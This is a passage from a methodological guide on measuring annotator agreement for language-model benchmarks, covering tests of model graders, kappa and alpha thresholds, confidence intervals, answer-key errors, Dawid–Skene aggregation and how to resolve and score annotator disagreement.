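4. Repeat the draw many times, 300 in the main results, to see how much alpha varies with the choice of items.
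5. Average the results for the original group and for the altered groups.
6. Run two one-sided t-tests, one to rule out a fall in alpha larger than the margin and the other to rule out a rise larger than the margin. If both give a p-value below 0.05, the model counts as equivalent to a person.

The last step is an equivalence test, which starts from the assumption that the model differs meaningfully from people and rejects it only if the data rule it out. An ordinary significance test assumes no difference, so a small, noisy study that failed to detect one could be mistaken for evidence that the model matches people.

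He and colleagues applied the method to GPT-4o mini on 100 MovieLens films, which people rated from 1 to 5, and 100 political statements from PolitiFact, which crowdworkers rated for truthfulness on a three-level scale. As a control, they also replaced people's labels with random ones.

| | MovieLens | PolitiFact |
|---|---|---|
| People in the group | 19 | 43 |
| Alpha, people only | 0.199 | 0.098 |
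| Alpha with the model | 0.199 | 0.100 |
| Alpha with random labels | 0.164 | 0.090 |
| Margin | 0.025 | 0.034 |
| Larger of the model's two p-values | 0.004 | 0.155 |

The model was statistically indistinguishable from a person on MovieLens but not on PolitiFact. He and colleagues suggest that rating films mostly requires familiarity with common opinions, while fact-checking requires knowledge and evidence. They note that the model avoided calling statements simply true or false.

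The PolitiFact result is weaker evidence against the model than it seems. Replacing a person with the model changed alpha by only 0.002, well inside the margin, but the results were too noisy for the test to establish equivalence. Even replacing a person with random labels lowered alpha by only 0.008. Each of the 43 people labelled only some of the items, so replacing any one of them has little effect on alpha, regardless of the quality of the substitute's labels.

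The MovieLens t-tests have a different problem. They use the number of bootstrap rounds as their sample size, and the p-values tended to fall as the researchers added rounds. More rounds only resample the same 100 films, so they shouldn't strengthen the conclusion. Blending in with the human raters also meant matching a group that agreed only slightly better than chance, with an alpha of 0.199.

Omar and colleagues fix several of these problems. For each item, their test draws three human labels at random and replaces one with the model's. The model passes if, in at least 95% of bootstrap samples, the mixed panel's disagreement is no more than 10% higher than the human panel's. With a human alpha of 0.60, for example, the mixed panel's alpha could fall to 0.56. Extra rounds don't create false certainty because the decision comes directly from the bootstrap samples. Annotators can each label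 different items, and a model that increases agreement can pass, whereas an equivalence test may reject it for being too consistent. They advise using the test only where human alpha is at least 0.2, because in their simulations a model giving random answers began to pass once human alpha fell below 0.1. Both of He and colleagues' datasets would miss the recommended minimum, MovieLens only narrowly.

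### How well graders do

Omar and colleagues applied this test to 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, and found that models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. Counting the best of up to five prompting methods for each model raised that to 95, or 47%. The higher figure is somewhat generous, because a model with several attempts has more chances to pass by luck. A project that tries several prompts should test the best one on fresh items.

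The task mattered more than the choice of model. With the standard prompt, every text model passed on a set of restaurant reviews, and none passed on a dataset about loneliness. High agreement among people doesn't mean that a task is easy for a model. People agreed almost perfectly on the loneliness dataset, with an alpha of 0.90, but the best model lowered the mixed panel's alpha to 0.61.

One image dataset also had independent reference labels, so the researchers could check whether the combinations of model and prompt that passed the test were accurate. Eight of the nine combinations that were at least as accurate as an average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is good evidence for the test, although recognising everyday objects is very different from judging medical advice.

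Model graders can also give different verdicts when they judge the same case again. In the MT-Bench table, Llama 3.1's agreement with its own earlier verdicts was about as poor as its agreement with people, and even Qwen3 gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of cases. On the simpler task of deciding whether a summary contradicted its source, self-agreement was 0.33 for Llama 3.1 and 0.79 for Qwen3. These are open-weight models from 2024 and 2025, so newer graders may be more consistent, but a project can easily check its own grader by running it several times.

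A language model's verdicts can vary between runs because it normally chooses its words partly at random. Stanford AIMS Lab recommends turning this randomness off, which makes the verdicts repeatable but not necessarily correct. Haldar and Hockenmaier found that a majority vote of three ordinary runs worked better. On the summary task, Qwen3's accuracy (averaged over the two labels) was 80.6% with a majority vote and 79.2% without randomness, and the distilled DeepSeek-R1 scored 72.3% and 69.3%. The gains are small, and three runs cost three times as much as one.

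Evidence is mixed on whether model graders agree better with experts or non-experts. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) compared 11 models with human labels on 20 datasets. On graded ratings, every model correlated better with non-experts than with experts. They speculate that non-experts and models both rely on surface features, while experts apply stricter criteria. But the expert and non-expert averages cover different sets of tasks, which could explain part of the gap. On SummEval, where experts and crowdworkers rated the same summaries, the models that Haldar and Hockenmaier tested generally agreed somewhat better with the experts. Agreement varied by criterion. Their best result was 0.726 for factual consistency, fairly close to the 0.798 between experts, but agreement on fluency was low and sometimes negative.

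### What human labels are still needed for

Each new grading task needs its own set of human labels, because a grader's success on one task is weak evidence of success on another. Omar and colleagues found that about 100 items with at least three human labels each were often enough, although two-way choices such as "safe" or "unsafe" need more. For the ibuprofen project, having three doctors judge 100 answers at $15 per judgement would cost $4,500. The organisers should repeat the check if they change the grader, the prompt or the rubric. Companies can also update or retire a proprietary model, as Bavaresco and colleagues warn, so an old validation may no longer apply.

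People also have to check whose judgement the grader reproduces. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed Omar and colleagues' test when compared with all the annotators together. When the researchers repeated the test within each of 13 demographic groups, only one model passed in every group, and the other three failed among Latinx annotators. A project can run this check only if it has enough labels from each group.

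Comparing a model with annotators cannot reveal mistakes that both make. Finding those mistakes requires evidence from beyond the annotators, such as a review by other specialists, clinical guidelines or records of patient outcomes.

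## Judging whether agreement is high enough

A researcher who calculates an alpha of 0.72 still has to decide whether the labels are good enough to use. Researchers often decide by comparing the figure with one of two published scales, but neither scale was designed for language-model evaluation.

### Where the usual cut-offs come from

The better-known scale comes from Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*:

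| Kappa | Strength of agreement |
|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor |
| 0–0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21–0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41–0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61–0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81–1.00 | Almost perfect |

Landis and Koch gave no evidence for these boundaries. They called the divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks so that they could use consistent wording when discussing one example in a paper on statistical methods. In the example, two neurologists sorted patients into four classes, from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or none. They chose the same class for 64 of the 149 Winnipeg patients. This gives a kappa of 0.21, which counts as "fair", but one more disagreement would have lowered it to "slight".

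The other scale, from a 1980 textbook by Krippendorff, has two cut-offs, 0.80 and 0.667. Reidsma and Carletta explain the reasoning behind 0.80 in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*. In content analysis, researchers label texts and then look for correlations between variables, and Krippendorff observed that these correlations "tend to be insignificant" if reliability is below 0.8. Between 0.667 and 0.80 he allowed only "highly tentative and cautious" conclusions. By 2004 he considered even 0.80 "a pretty low standard".

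The two scales contradict each other. A coefficient of 0.65 is "substantial" on the first and too low even for tentative conclusions on the second, so authors can cite whichever scale suits them. The choice of coefficient matters just as much. When Pradhan and colleagues compared GPT-4o's scores for legal documents with a person's, they got 0.35 ("fair") from unweighted Cohen's kappa, 0.70 (good enough for tentative conclusions) from Krippendorff's alpha and 0.78 ("substantial") from AC2 with quadratic weights.

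The deeper objection is that no single cut-off can suit every use. *Assessing agreement using Cohen’s kappa*, a statistics guide from the University of York, makes this point about medical measurements, and James cites criticism that fixed thresholds are too rigid for complex or subjective tasks. Reidsma and Carletta reject a single threshold altogether, because two datasets with the same coefficient can contain very different kinds of error.

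Fixed thresholds have one advantage in that authors can't move them after seeing their results. A project can keep that advantage by choosing its own minimum in advance and explaining the choice. Hayes and Krippendorff also take this approach, letting the research problem determine the minimum.

### When one label is rare

Prevalence, the share of items in each category, can change a coefficient dramatically. Suppose the family doctor and the kidney specialist judge two sets of 100 chatbot answers and agree on 90 in each:

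| | Balanced set | Skewed set |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "acceptable" | 45 | 85 |
| Only the family doctor says "acceptable" | 5 | 5 |
| Only the specialist says "acceptable" | 5 | 5 |
| Both say "unacceptable" | 45 | 5 |
| Percentage agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Agreement on "acceptable" | 90% | 94% |
| Agreement on "unacceptable" | 90% | 50% |

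The last two rows show how often, when one doctor gave a label, the other gave the same one. In the skewed set, each doctor rejected ten answers, but the other doctor rejected only five of those ten.

When two annotators each choose one of two labels 90% of the time instead of 50%, kappa's expected agreement rises from 0.50 to 0.82, while AC1's falls from 0.50 to 0.18. Statisticians have argued for decades about which result is misleading.

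Kappa can be criticised because it may fall even when the annotators' accuracy stays the same. Suppose two doctors each judge 95% of answers correctly, whichever label is right, and their errors are independent. Their kappa will be about 0.81 if half the answers are unacceptable, but about 0.45 if only 5% are.

Experimental evidence supports this complaint. *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities* reports 384 rating sessions, each with 100 pairs of ratings, in which the researchers varied the rating categories, the skew and the difficulty of the task. Percentage agreement best predicted true reliability, with an r² of 0.84 (where 1 would be perfect prediction), but it overestimated reliability by 13 percentage points on average. Pi, kappa and alpha were the worst predictors of the seven measures, with an r² of about 0.31.

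Kappa's defenders reply that reliable annotators must be able to tell the categories apart, and that agreeing on the common one is easy. In an extreme case, Artstein's two psychiatrists agreed on 99% of patients but never on who was paranoid. Similarly, if the imaginary doctors each labelled 1,000 answers, of which 50 were unacceptable, each would correctly reject about 48 and wrongly reject another 48. Half of their "unacceptable" labels would be wrong, and they would report almost twice the true rate of bad answers.

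Both sides are right, because they are answering different questions. A low kappa on skewed data is weak evidence that the doctors are careless, but it does indicate that the rare label is unreliable in this dataset. A safety benchmark exists largely to find the rare dangerous answer, so its organisers should take the 0.44 seriously. Reporting only the AC1 of 0.88 would hide the problem, while reporting agreement separately for each label makes the problem obvious without requiring readers to take a side.

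Organisers can measure agreement on a rare label more precisely by including extra examples of it in the test, but the resulting coefficient reflects the test's mix of labels rather than the full dataset's. This may have affected the agreement reported in *SPOT* (2025), for which Berriche, Nouri and colleagues labelled 43,305 French Facebook comments according to whether they challenged or interrupted a discussion. Only 9.9% of the comments did. Three people labelled a sample of 500, and the published agreement figures imply that between 20% and 39% of the labels there were positive, depending on how the researchers counted raw agreement. The alpha of 0.80 would probably have been lower on a sample with the same share of positives as the whole collection.

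The same dispute arises over scores. In *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* (Hüsünbeyi, Mouilleron and colleagues, 2026), two people scored language models' work on German fact-checks from 0 to 10 for six qualities. Their agreement averaged only 0.157 by alpha but 0.764 by AC2. Their scores differed by 0.84 points on average, and 73% of pairs were within one point. For the coherence of the models' justifications, alpha was −0.043 even though 92% of pairs were within one point.

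Hüsünbeyi and colleagues attribute the low alpha mainly to scores that fell within a narrow range, and see little sign of serious disagreement. That explanation fits the data, but it doesn't make the high AC2 reassuring. If two people each tossed a coin to give every answer an 8 or a 9, AC2 with quadratic weights on the full scale would be about 0.99 and alpha about zero. The annotators agreed that most of the work was of similar quality, but their scores give little evidence of which fact-checks the models handled better.

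Neither coefficient shows whether the annotators agreed on which model was best, because the researchers averaged each person's scores for the three models before calculating agreement. Anyone using the scores to rank models would need to calculate agreement on the differences between the models' scores.

### How precise the coefficient is

A coefficient from 100 answers is an estimate, and another 100 would give a different one. A simple formula for large samples gives kappa's standard error, which is the typical size of this variation:

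standard error = √(observed agreement × (1 − observed agreement) ÷ number of items) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

The first part is √(0.90 × 0.10 ÷ 100), or 0.03, for both sets. Dividing by 0.50 gives a standard error of 0.06 for the balanced set, and dividing by 0.18 gives 0.167 for the skewed one. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate:

| | Kappa | 95% interval | Items needed for ±0.10 |
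|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced set | 0.80 | 0.68–0.92 | about 140 |
| Skewed set | 0.44 | 0.12–0.77 | about 1,070 |

On Landis and Koch's scale, the skewed result could be anything from "slight" to "substantial". The interval is wide because only 15 of the 100 answers received an "unacceptable" label from either doctor. The formula is also approximate, since it treats expected agreement as if the organisers knew it exactly.

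Bootstrap resampling, which some tests of model graders use, avoids that assumption and works for any coefficient. The organisers draw 100 answers from the original 100, putting each one back before drawing the next, and recalculate kappa. Each answer they draw keeps all its labels. They repeat this several thousand times, then discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of the results. The remaining range is the 95% interval.

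In the skewed set, one draw might include two of the answers that both doctors rejected, and another might include nine. The spread in kappa across draws shows how much it depends on those few answers.

Berriche and colleagues used 500 bootstrap draws and got an interval of 0.75 to 0.86 around their alpha of 0.80. They cite both published scales and conclude that they have a "high-quality gold standard dataset". But if the bootstrap results were roughly symmetrical, about 45% of them were below 0.80, so the data hardly show that the labels pass that threshold. Their sample also included up to five comments from the same post. These comments may be hard to label for the same reasons, so drawing whole posts would have been safer than drawing single comments.

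Hayes and Krippendorff use the bootstrap to estimate the probability that true alpha is below a chosen minimum. In their example, five people rated how 40 newspaper articles portrayed a political candidate's chances, and alpha was 0.76. They estimated a 95% probability that true alpha was below 0.80, but only about a 1% probability that it was below 0.70. Their method resamples pairs of judgements instead of whole articles, which could make the confidence interval too narrow if articles vary a lot in difficulty. They consider it irrelevant to test whether agreement is better than chance, as is commonly done, because data can easily pass that test and still be too unreliable to use.

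These intervals all show how the result might change if the same two doctors judged other answers, but not how it might change if two other doctors judged the same answers.

### Agreement and correctness

When two doctors disagree on a yes-or-no question that has one right answer, exactly one of them is wrong. If they disagree on 10 of 100 such questions, their average error rate is at least 5%. It could be much higher, because both doctors could be wrong on any of the 90 questions where they agree.

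Shared training can cause such errors, as with the two family doctors who had both learned that a few days of ibuprofen never hurts. Crude instructions can too. If the rule were "mark the answer acceptable if it tells the patient to see a doctor", two careful people would agree almost perfectly, and both would approve an answer that gave a lethal dose but included that advice. If both annotators copied the same chatbot, the coefficient would mostly measure how consistently the chatbot answered.

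Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, warns that agreement can also be deceptively high if the annotators know each other well, have a stake in the outcome or received undocumented training. Many projects in which the authors label their own data meet all three conditions.

Labels with low agreement can still be useful. Suppose that on every question, each person has a 55% chance of preferring model A's answer to model B's, and 1,000 comparisons produce 550 votes for A. One person's vote on a pair of answers would not help predict another's, so alpha would be about zero. Yet the 95% interval for A's share would be roughly 52% to 58%, which is good evidence that people prefer A overall. These votes could be used to compare the two models, though not as reference labels for individual pairs.

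Whether the errors follow a pattern matters more. Reidsma and Carletta created artificial data with known correct labels, corrupted the labels to imitate annotators' mistakes, and trained a classifier on them. They then scored the classifier against both the corrupted labels and the true ones. When the mistakes were random, the classifier was more accurate than its score on the corrupted labels suggested, because some of its correct answers didn't match those labels. When the simulated mistakes overused one label, the classifier learned to overuse it too, and its score was often too high. If the underlying pattern in the data was weak, this could happen even at a kappa above 0.80.

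A language model that shares the annotators' habits can benefit in the same way. Organisers should therefore look at the disagreements themselves. If they all go in the same direction, as the two doctors' 20 disagreements did in the earlier example, collecting more labels from the same two annotators will not remove the difference in their standards.

### Whether people's agreement limits a model's score

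A model can score higher than the rate at which human annotators agree with each other, though researchers sometimes treat that rate as the maximum. James cites work that rejects it as a hard ceiling. Suppose two annotators are each right on 90% of yes-or-no items and make independent errors. They would agree with each other on 82% of items, but a perfect model would agree with either of them on 90%. If the reference labels came from a majority vote of three such annotators, about 97% of the labels would be right, so a perfect model would score about 97%.

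The accuracy of the reference labels limits the score of a model that is always right, but a model that makes the same mistakes as the annotators can score higher.

If people disagree about whether a joke is funny because their tastes differ, the organisers could test how well a model predicts the share of people who will find it funny. Accuracy is the wrong measure here because no single answer can match everyone's judgement.

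### Wrong answer keys and close rankings

Errors in the reference labels matter most when models' scores are high and close together. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions and the reference labels are wrong for 60 of them. A model that answered every question correctly would score 94%. A model that scores 96% must have received credit for wrong answers to at least 20 questions.

Now suppose model A scores 93% and model B scores 91%:

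| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the key on the 940 sound questions | 900 | 910 |
| Matches the key on the 60 faulty questions | 30 | 0 |
| Published score | 93% | 91% |
| Right answers on the 60 faulty questions | 30 | 60 |
| True accuracy | 93% | 97% |

Model A appears to lead by two points but is really four points behind. This could happen if A's training data included the faulty key, or if A had learned the same misconception that the question writers held.

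The example is deliberately extreme, but a much smaller difference could reverse the ranking. Whenever A matches a wrong key and B gives the right answer, A is marked right and B wrong, which shifts the gap by two questions in A's favour. Ten such questions would account for A's whole lead of 20 questions, and correcting 11 would put B ahead. If the two models matched wrong keys equally often, the errors would not change which model led. A two-point gap can therefore reflect a real difference, but nobody can tell without looking at the faulty questions.

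Ordinary error bars don't account for errors in the answer key. Suppose A alone matches the key on 40 questions and B alone on 20. The usual 95% interval for A's lead would be about 0.5 to 3.5 points, which looks like a real difference. A benchmark ten times as large would narrow the interval, but the same 6% of wrong keys could still reverse the ranking.

Checking the 60 questions on which the models' results differ would settle most of the uncertainty and cost far less than checking all 1,000. The organisers would still need to check a random sample to estimate the benchmark's overall error rate, because questions on which models differ are probably more likely than others to have faulty answer keys.

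### A decision based on how people will use the labels

Organisers can use the following procedure to decide whether agreement is high enough:

1. Before measuring agreement, write down what the labels are for and which conclusion would change if too many were wrong.
2. Decide what error rate that conclusion can tolerate, and convert it into a minimum coefficient. For yes-or-no labels that are evenly split, if both annotators make independent errors at the same rate, kappa is (1 − 2 × error rate)². An error rate of 1% gives 0.96, 5% gives 0.81, 10% gives 0.64 and 20% gives 0.36.
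3. Compare the minimum with the lower end of the confidence interval. If the interval includes the minimum, label more items before deciding.
4. Calculate agreement for each label separately, and check whether the disagreements mostly go one way.
5. Ask a specialist who did not write the instructions to check a random sample of labels on which the annotators agreed. If the specialist finds no errors in 100, the true error rate could still be about 3%.

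The conversion in step 2 shows why an agreement of 0.80 can be too low for a leaderboard. It corresponds to about 5% of labels being wrong even if the annotators share no errors at all. For other uses, a much lower figure may be enough:

| Use of the labels | What the organisers need |
|---|---|
| Publish each label as correct, or have one person label the remaining items | High agreement between individual annotators on every label, plus an independent check |
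| Compare models with clearly different average scores | Enough items, and errors that don't favour one model; individual agreement can be low |
| Rank models whose scores are close | Fewer wrong labels than half the gap between the models |
| Count rare dangerous answers | High agreement on "dangerous", measured on enough examples of it |
| Show how opinion divides | No minimum agreement, but evidence that each person answers consistently |

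The organisers could reasonably use the labels from the two doctors' skewed set to tell a model whose answers are nearly always acceptable from one that fails half the time. Ten answers were rejected by one or both doctors, but the doctors disagreed about five of them, so the organisers shouldn't publish the ten as examples of dangerous advice.

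## Resolving disagreement and judging individual annotators

Suppose two family doctors label a chatbot's answer about ibuprofen acceptable, and a kidney specialist labels it unacceptable. The best way for the organisers to resolve the disagreement depends on why the doctors disagreed, so taking the majority label may not be the right choice.

### Finding the cause

Each common cause of disagreement leaves a different sign in the data:

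| Cause | Example | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | A doctor means B but clicks A | She reverses her own label when she sees the item again |
| Unclear instructions | No rule covers short courses of ibuprofen | Disputes cluster on one type of item, and annotators' reasons show different readings of the rules |
| Missing knowledge | A doctor doesn't know that lisinopril adds to the risk | The split follows training, and people change their labels when they see the evidence |
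| Ambiguous item | A patient doesn't mention his other drugs | People with the same training split, and their reasons assume different facts |
| Difference of professional opinion | Two doctors tolerate different levels of risk | Each keeps the same label on a second look and takes the same side on similar items |

Labels alone rarely reveal why annotators disagree, so organisers should also collect a one-sentence reason for each label and show annotators some items twice. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) did both. Four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences by whether one sentence implied the other, contradicted it or did neither. They could choose several labels but had to give a reason for each. At least a month later, they judged whether each reason made sense, including their own, without being told who had written it.

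In a second round, the annotators no longer endorsed 221 of their 1,933 reasons. The researchers counted a label as an error if nobody who had chosen it still stood by their reason, which removed 129 of 878 distinct labels. The items still had 1.5 labels each on average, which means much of the variation was not due to errors. The researchers had chosen items that earlier annotators disputed, so other datasets may have less variation. The second round took each person about 15 hours, after 26 for the first. At $60 an hour, a second round with four specialists would cost $3,600.

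Missing information is another common cause. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 doctors on whether chatbot answers met particular rubric criteria. The doctors disagreed on 22.5% of cases. For some of the questions, a separate group of doctors had recorded what kind of uncertainty was present:

| Uncertainty in the question | Cases with disagreement |
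|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

Surprisingly, genuine medical uncertainty made almost no difference to how much doctors disagreed. Perhaps doctors can agree that an answer handles uncertainty well even when nobody knows the best treatment. Adding missing details to questions might prevent some disputes, but these categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. No doctor judged the same case twice, so the data can't show how much of the rest came from slips.

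### Six ways to handle A, A, B

If each label costs $15 and a senior physician charges $30 to settle an item, the organisers have these options:

| Remedy | Result for A, A, B | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Revise the instructions and relabel | Perhaps B, B, B under a new rule on short courses | $45, plus the time to write the rule and relabel similar items |
| Majority vote | A | None |
| Discussion | A or B, depending on who persuades whom | $30 for ten minutes of three doctors' time |
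| Senior adjudicator | Whichever label she chooses | $30 |
| Drop the item | No label | None, but the $45 already spent is wasted |
| Keep the full distribution | 67% A, 33% B | None, but $15 for each further label |

**Revising the instructions** is the best remedy if they caused the dispute, because it also prevents later disputes. But relabelling costs grow quickly. If 60 items involve short courses, having three doctors relabel them all costs $2,700.

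**Majority vote** works well for correcting careless mistakes, since two people seldom make the same one. It is much less reliable when people interpret an item differently. In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) collected 100 new labels each for items on which only three of five earlier annotators had agreed. The majority label changed for 25% of these items in one dataset and 32% in another. For example, three of the original five annotators thought that a woman wearing headphones must be listening to music, but 93 of the 100 new ones said the description didn't settle it.

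A narrow majority can be almost meaningless. *SessionIntentBench* (2025), a benchmark about online shoppers' intentions, takes its reference labels from majority votes among three annotators. On one of its tasks, the annotators split two to one on 66% of items, compared with the 75% expected if they had tossed coins.

**Discussion** lets the specialist explain what the family doctors missed, but confident or senior people may win regardless of the evidence. *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* warns of bias from vocal leaders and finds that the way a three-expert panel resolves its differences matters. The doctors could reduce this risk by exchanging written reasons anonymously before they talk. In *Judgment Sieve* (2023), groups discuss a disputed item to write a guideline for similar ones, so one meeting can help resolve several items.

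Some disagreements remain after careful discussion. Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication*, studied 36 experts who classified stages of sleep and adjudicated 4,543 cases. The experts' backgrounds, the quality of the data and the clarity of the guidelines affected whether they disagreed at first and whether they could resolve the disagreement.

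A senior adjudicator always produces a label, but it may be only one more opinion. In *AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026), five emergency physicians independently judged how urgently each patient needed care. An expert who reviewed 20 of the most disputed cases agreed with the panel's median label on only six. Adjudicators are most useful when they know something the annotators didn't, and they should record their reasons so that others can check them.

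**Dropping the item** avoids publishing a doubtful label, but it changes what the benchmark measures, as a later part of this section explains.

**Keeping the distribution** of labels is the most honest choice when several are defensible. Organisers can then check whether a model's answers, over repeated runs, divide in the same proportions as the experts' labels. None of the 12 models that Linzmayer and colleagues tested came close to matching the doctors' proportions on disputed cases, and the models' answers were generally less varied than the doctors'. Three labels per case are too few for this comparison. If two of three doctors choose A, the 95% interval for the share of all doctors who would choose A runs from about 9% to 99%.

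### The Dawid–Skene method

Majority vote counts every annotator equally, even if one is far more accurate than the others. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, introduced a way to estimate annotators' error rates without an answer key. It works on a whole set of labelled items:

1. Guess the correct label for each item, usually by majority vote.
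2. Treat those guesses as correct and calculate each annotator's error rates. If 50 items are currently B and a doctor called 20 of them A, her chance of calling a B item A is 0.40. Also calculate what share of the items is A and what share is B.
3. Use these figures to recalculate the probability of each label for every item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results barely change. An item with an 89% probability of being B now counts as 0.89 of a B item in step 2.

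Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give an example that fits the three doctors. Suppose the method has estimated that 20% of items are A and that the doctors have these rates:

| | Calls an A item A | Calls a B item A |
|---|---|---|
| First family doctor | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Second family doctor | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Kidney specialist | 0.90 | 0.20 |

For the votes A, A, B, multiply the share of items with each label by the chance that such an item would receive these votes:

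- If the item is A: 0.20 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975
- If the item is B: 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768

The probability of A is 0.00975 ÷ (0.00975 + 0.0768), or 11%, although two of the three doctors chose it. This is partly because B is the more common label. If the labels were equally common, the probability of A would rise to 34%, but B would still be more likely because the specialist is more accurate.

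Separate error rates for each label also make it possible to use labels from biased annotators. If a strict doctor hardly ever accepts a bad answer, her acceptance is strong evidence that an answer is good, even though she often disagrees with her colleagues. A label from someone who clicks at random has no effect on the result, because that person is equally likely to choose it whichever label is correct.

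The method needs at least three annotators unless the organisers have other information. With two annotators and two possible labels, it must estimate five numbers (the share of items whose true label is A, and two error rates for each annotator), but the labels provide only three independent numbers. With three annotators, it must estimate seven numbers, and the labels provide seven.

*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated annotators whose error rates depended on the correct label, with three annotations per item. Dawid–Skene recovered 88.1% of the correct labels, and majority vote recovered 79.4%. The gap was smaller, 88.7% to 85.4%, when no annotators were deliberately bad and error rates were the same for both possible labels.

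The main weakness is the assumption, stated in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), that annotators make mistakes independently of one another on items with the same correct label. Suppose three family doctors and two kidney specialists judge 100 answers, of which 40 are acceptable. The specialists judge all of them correctly. The family doctors all believe that short courses of ibuprofen are harmless, so they wrongly accept the same 20 answers.

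The calculation starts from the majority vote, which counts 60 answers as acceptable. Judged against that vote, the family doctors seem to make no mistakes, while each specialist seems to wrongly reject 20 of the 60. The family doctors accepted those 20 because of a shared misconception, but when the method recalculates the probabilities, it gives each of the 20 a 100% probability of being acceptable, and further rounds don't change this.

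*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) shows that knowing the annotators' true error rates does not solve the problem of shared errors. In an example with three judges, a method that assumes independence chooses the wrong label with near certainty. The paper also proves that adding more judges may not help. It mainly concerns language models, which share training data, but doctors can share training too. *JABER* (2026) instead jointly estimates the probability that a label is correct and the probability that the judges share a bias.

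Organisers can look for shared errors by checking which annotators agree with each other. In the example, every dispute is between the family doctors and the specialists, which suggests a difference in knowledge or standards. Checking a few of those answers against clinical guidelines would show which group was right.

### What disappears with the disputed items

Dropping disputed questions can make a benchmark much easier. Suppose a model scores 90% on 800 undisputed questions and 55% on 200 disputed ones. Its overall score is 83%, but it rises to 90% if the organisers drop the disputed questions.

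*UrduMMLU* (2026), a collection of exam questions in Urdu, excluded 3,106 of 17,565 questions, 1,611 of them because annotators disagreed about the answer. This strict rule of dropping disputed questions keeps doubtful labels out of the answer key, but it also removes questions that one annotator merely found difficult.

Nie and colleagues found that models in 2020 were almost perfect on items with high human agreement and barely better than chance on items with low agreement, so a benchmark containing only high-agreement items would have looked solved. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing tasks flagged as faulty raised average scores on all five benchmarks tested. Every model in *JAMMEval* (2026) also scored higher after faulty questions about images were repaired or removed, although the rankings stayed largely the same.

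A higher score may be more accurate if the missing items had wrong keys or no clear answer. If they were hard but answerable, the benchmark has lost some of its most useful questions. Somebody has to read the items to tell which explanation is right, because either could produce the same scores.

Dropping disputed items can also make a benchmark narrower. In AcuityBench, doctors disagreed substantially on 133 of 362 patients' Reddit messages, but on only 61 of 369 cases from HealthBench. Removing every disputed case would cut the Reddit share of the benchmark from 40% to 33%. Linzmayer and colleagues avoided this loss by publishing the 217 disputed cases separately and calculating ordinary accuracy only on the others.

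Repairing an item is often better still. Reviewers for *BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering benchmark, removed a faulty question only if votes to remove it outnumbered votes to revise it. A project that drops items should report how many it dropped in each subject and, if possible, models' scores with and without them.

### Scoring annotators

The simplest way to score annotators is to calculate how often each one matches the majority. In the example with five doctors, this gives exactly the wrong result:

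| | Correct labels | Agreement with the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Each family doctor | 80% | 100% |
| Each kidney specialist | 100% | 80% |

A project that dismissed everyone below 85% would lose both specialists, and agreement among the remaining doctors would rise to 100%.

Some researchers exclude annotators for low agreement. *Neural models of factuality* (2018) describes a filter that removed one annotator and 4,179 labels because that person's agreement with others was unusually low. This may have been justified, but low agreement is only a reason to check an annotator's work more closely. Excluding unusual annotators may also do very little to reduce disagreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outlying doctors, the overall disagreement rate fell by just 0.06 percentage points.

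Planted test items, whose correct labels the organisers already know, are usually a better way to judge annotators. Nie and colleagues made about 10% of their items such tests, using examples on which more than 95% of 50 earlier annotators had agreed. They blocked anyone who scored below 75% on the tests or got four in a row wrong. This is a reasonable check of whether people are paying attention to ordinary sentences. In specialist work, annotators could share a misconception that the test would then treat as correct, so the answers should come from evidence such as clinical guidelines.

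Experts can fail a test because they reject its definitions. For *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026), two oncologists labelled the same 50 cancer cases. One matched the reference labels on all 50 and the other on only 34 (68%), which would have been low enough for Nie and colleagues to block a crowdworker. *OpenMTB-Audit* suggests that the second oncologist may have followed preferred clinical practice instead of applying the study's definitions strictly. If so, the organisers needed to explain or reconsider the definitions, and dismissing the oncologist would have hidden the problem.

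A short test can also fail good annotators by chance. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) included 15 control items in each medical expert's set. If a project used 15 such items and dismissed everyone who scored below 75%, a doctor who normally gets 85% right would have an 18% chance of dismissal.

An unusual pattern of answers can also be evidence of carelessness. SessionIntentBench screened out workers who overwhelmingly chose one option whatever the question, which suggested that they weren't engaging with the task. But if 90% of a chatbot's answers are acceptable, a careful annotator's labels will be lopsided too. Organisers should compare an annotator's labels with other people's labels for the same items, and read the annotator's reasons, before accusing them of carelessness.

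### Bonuses for accuracy and for matching others

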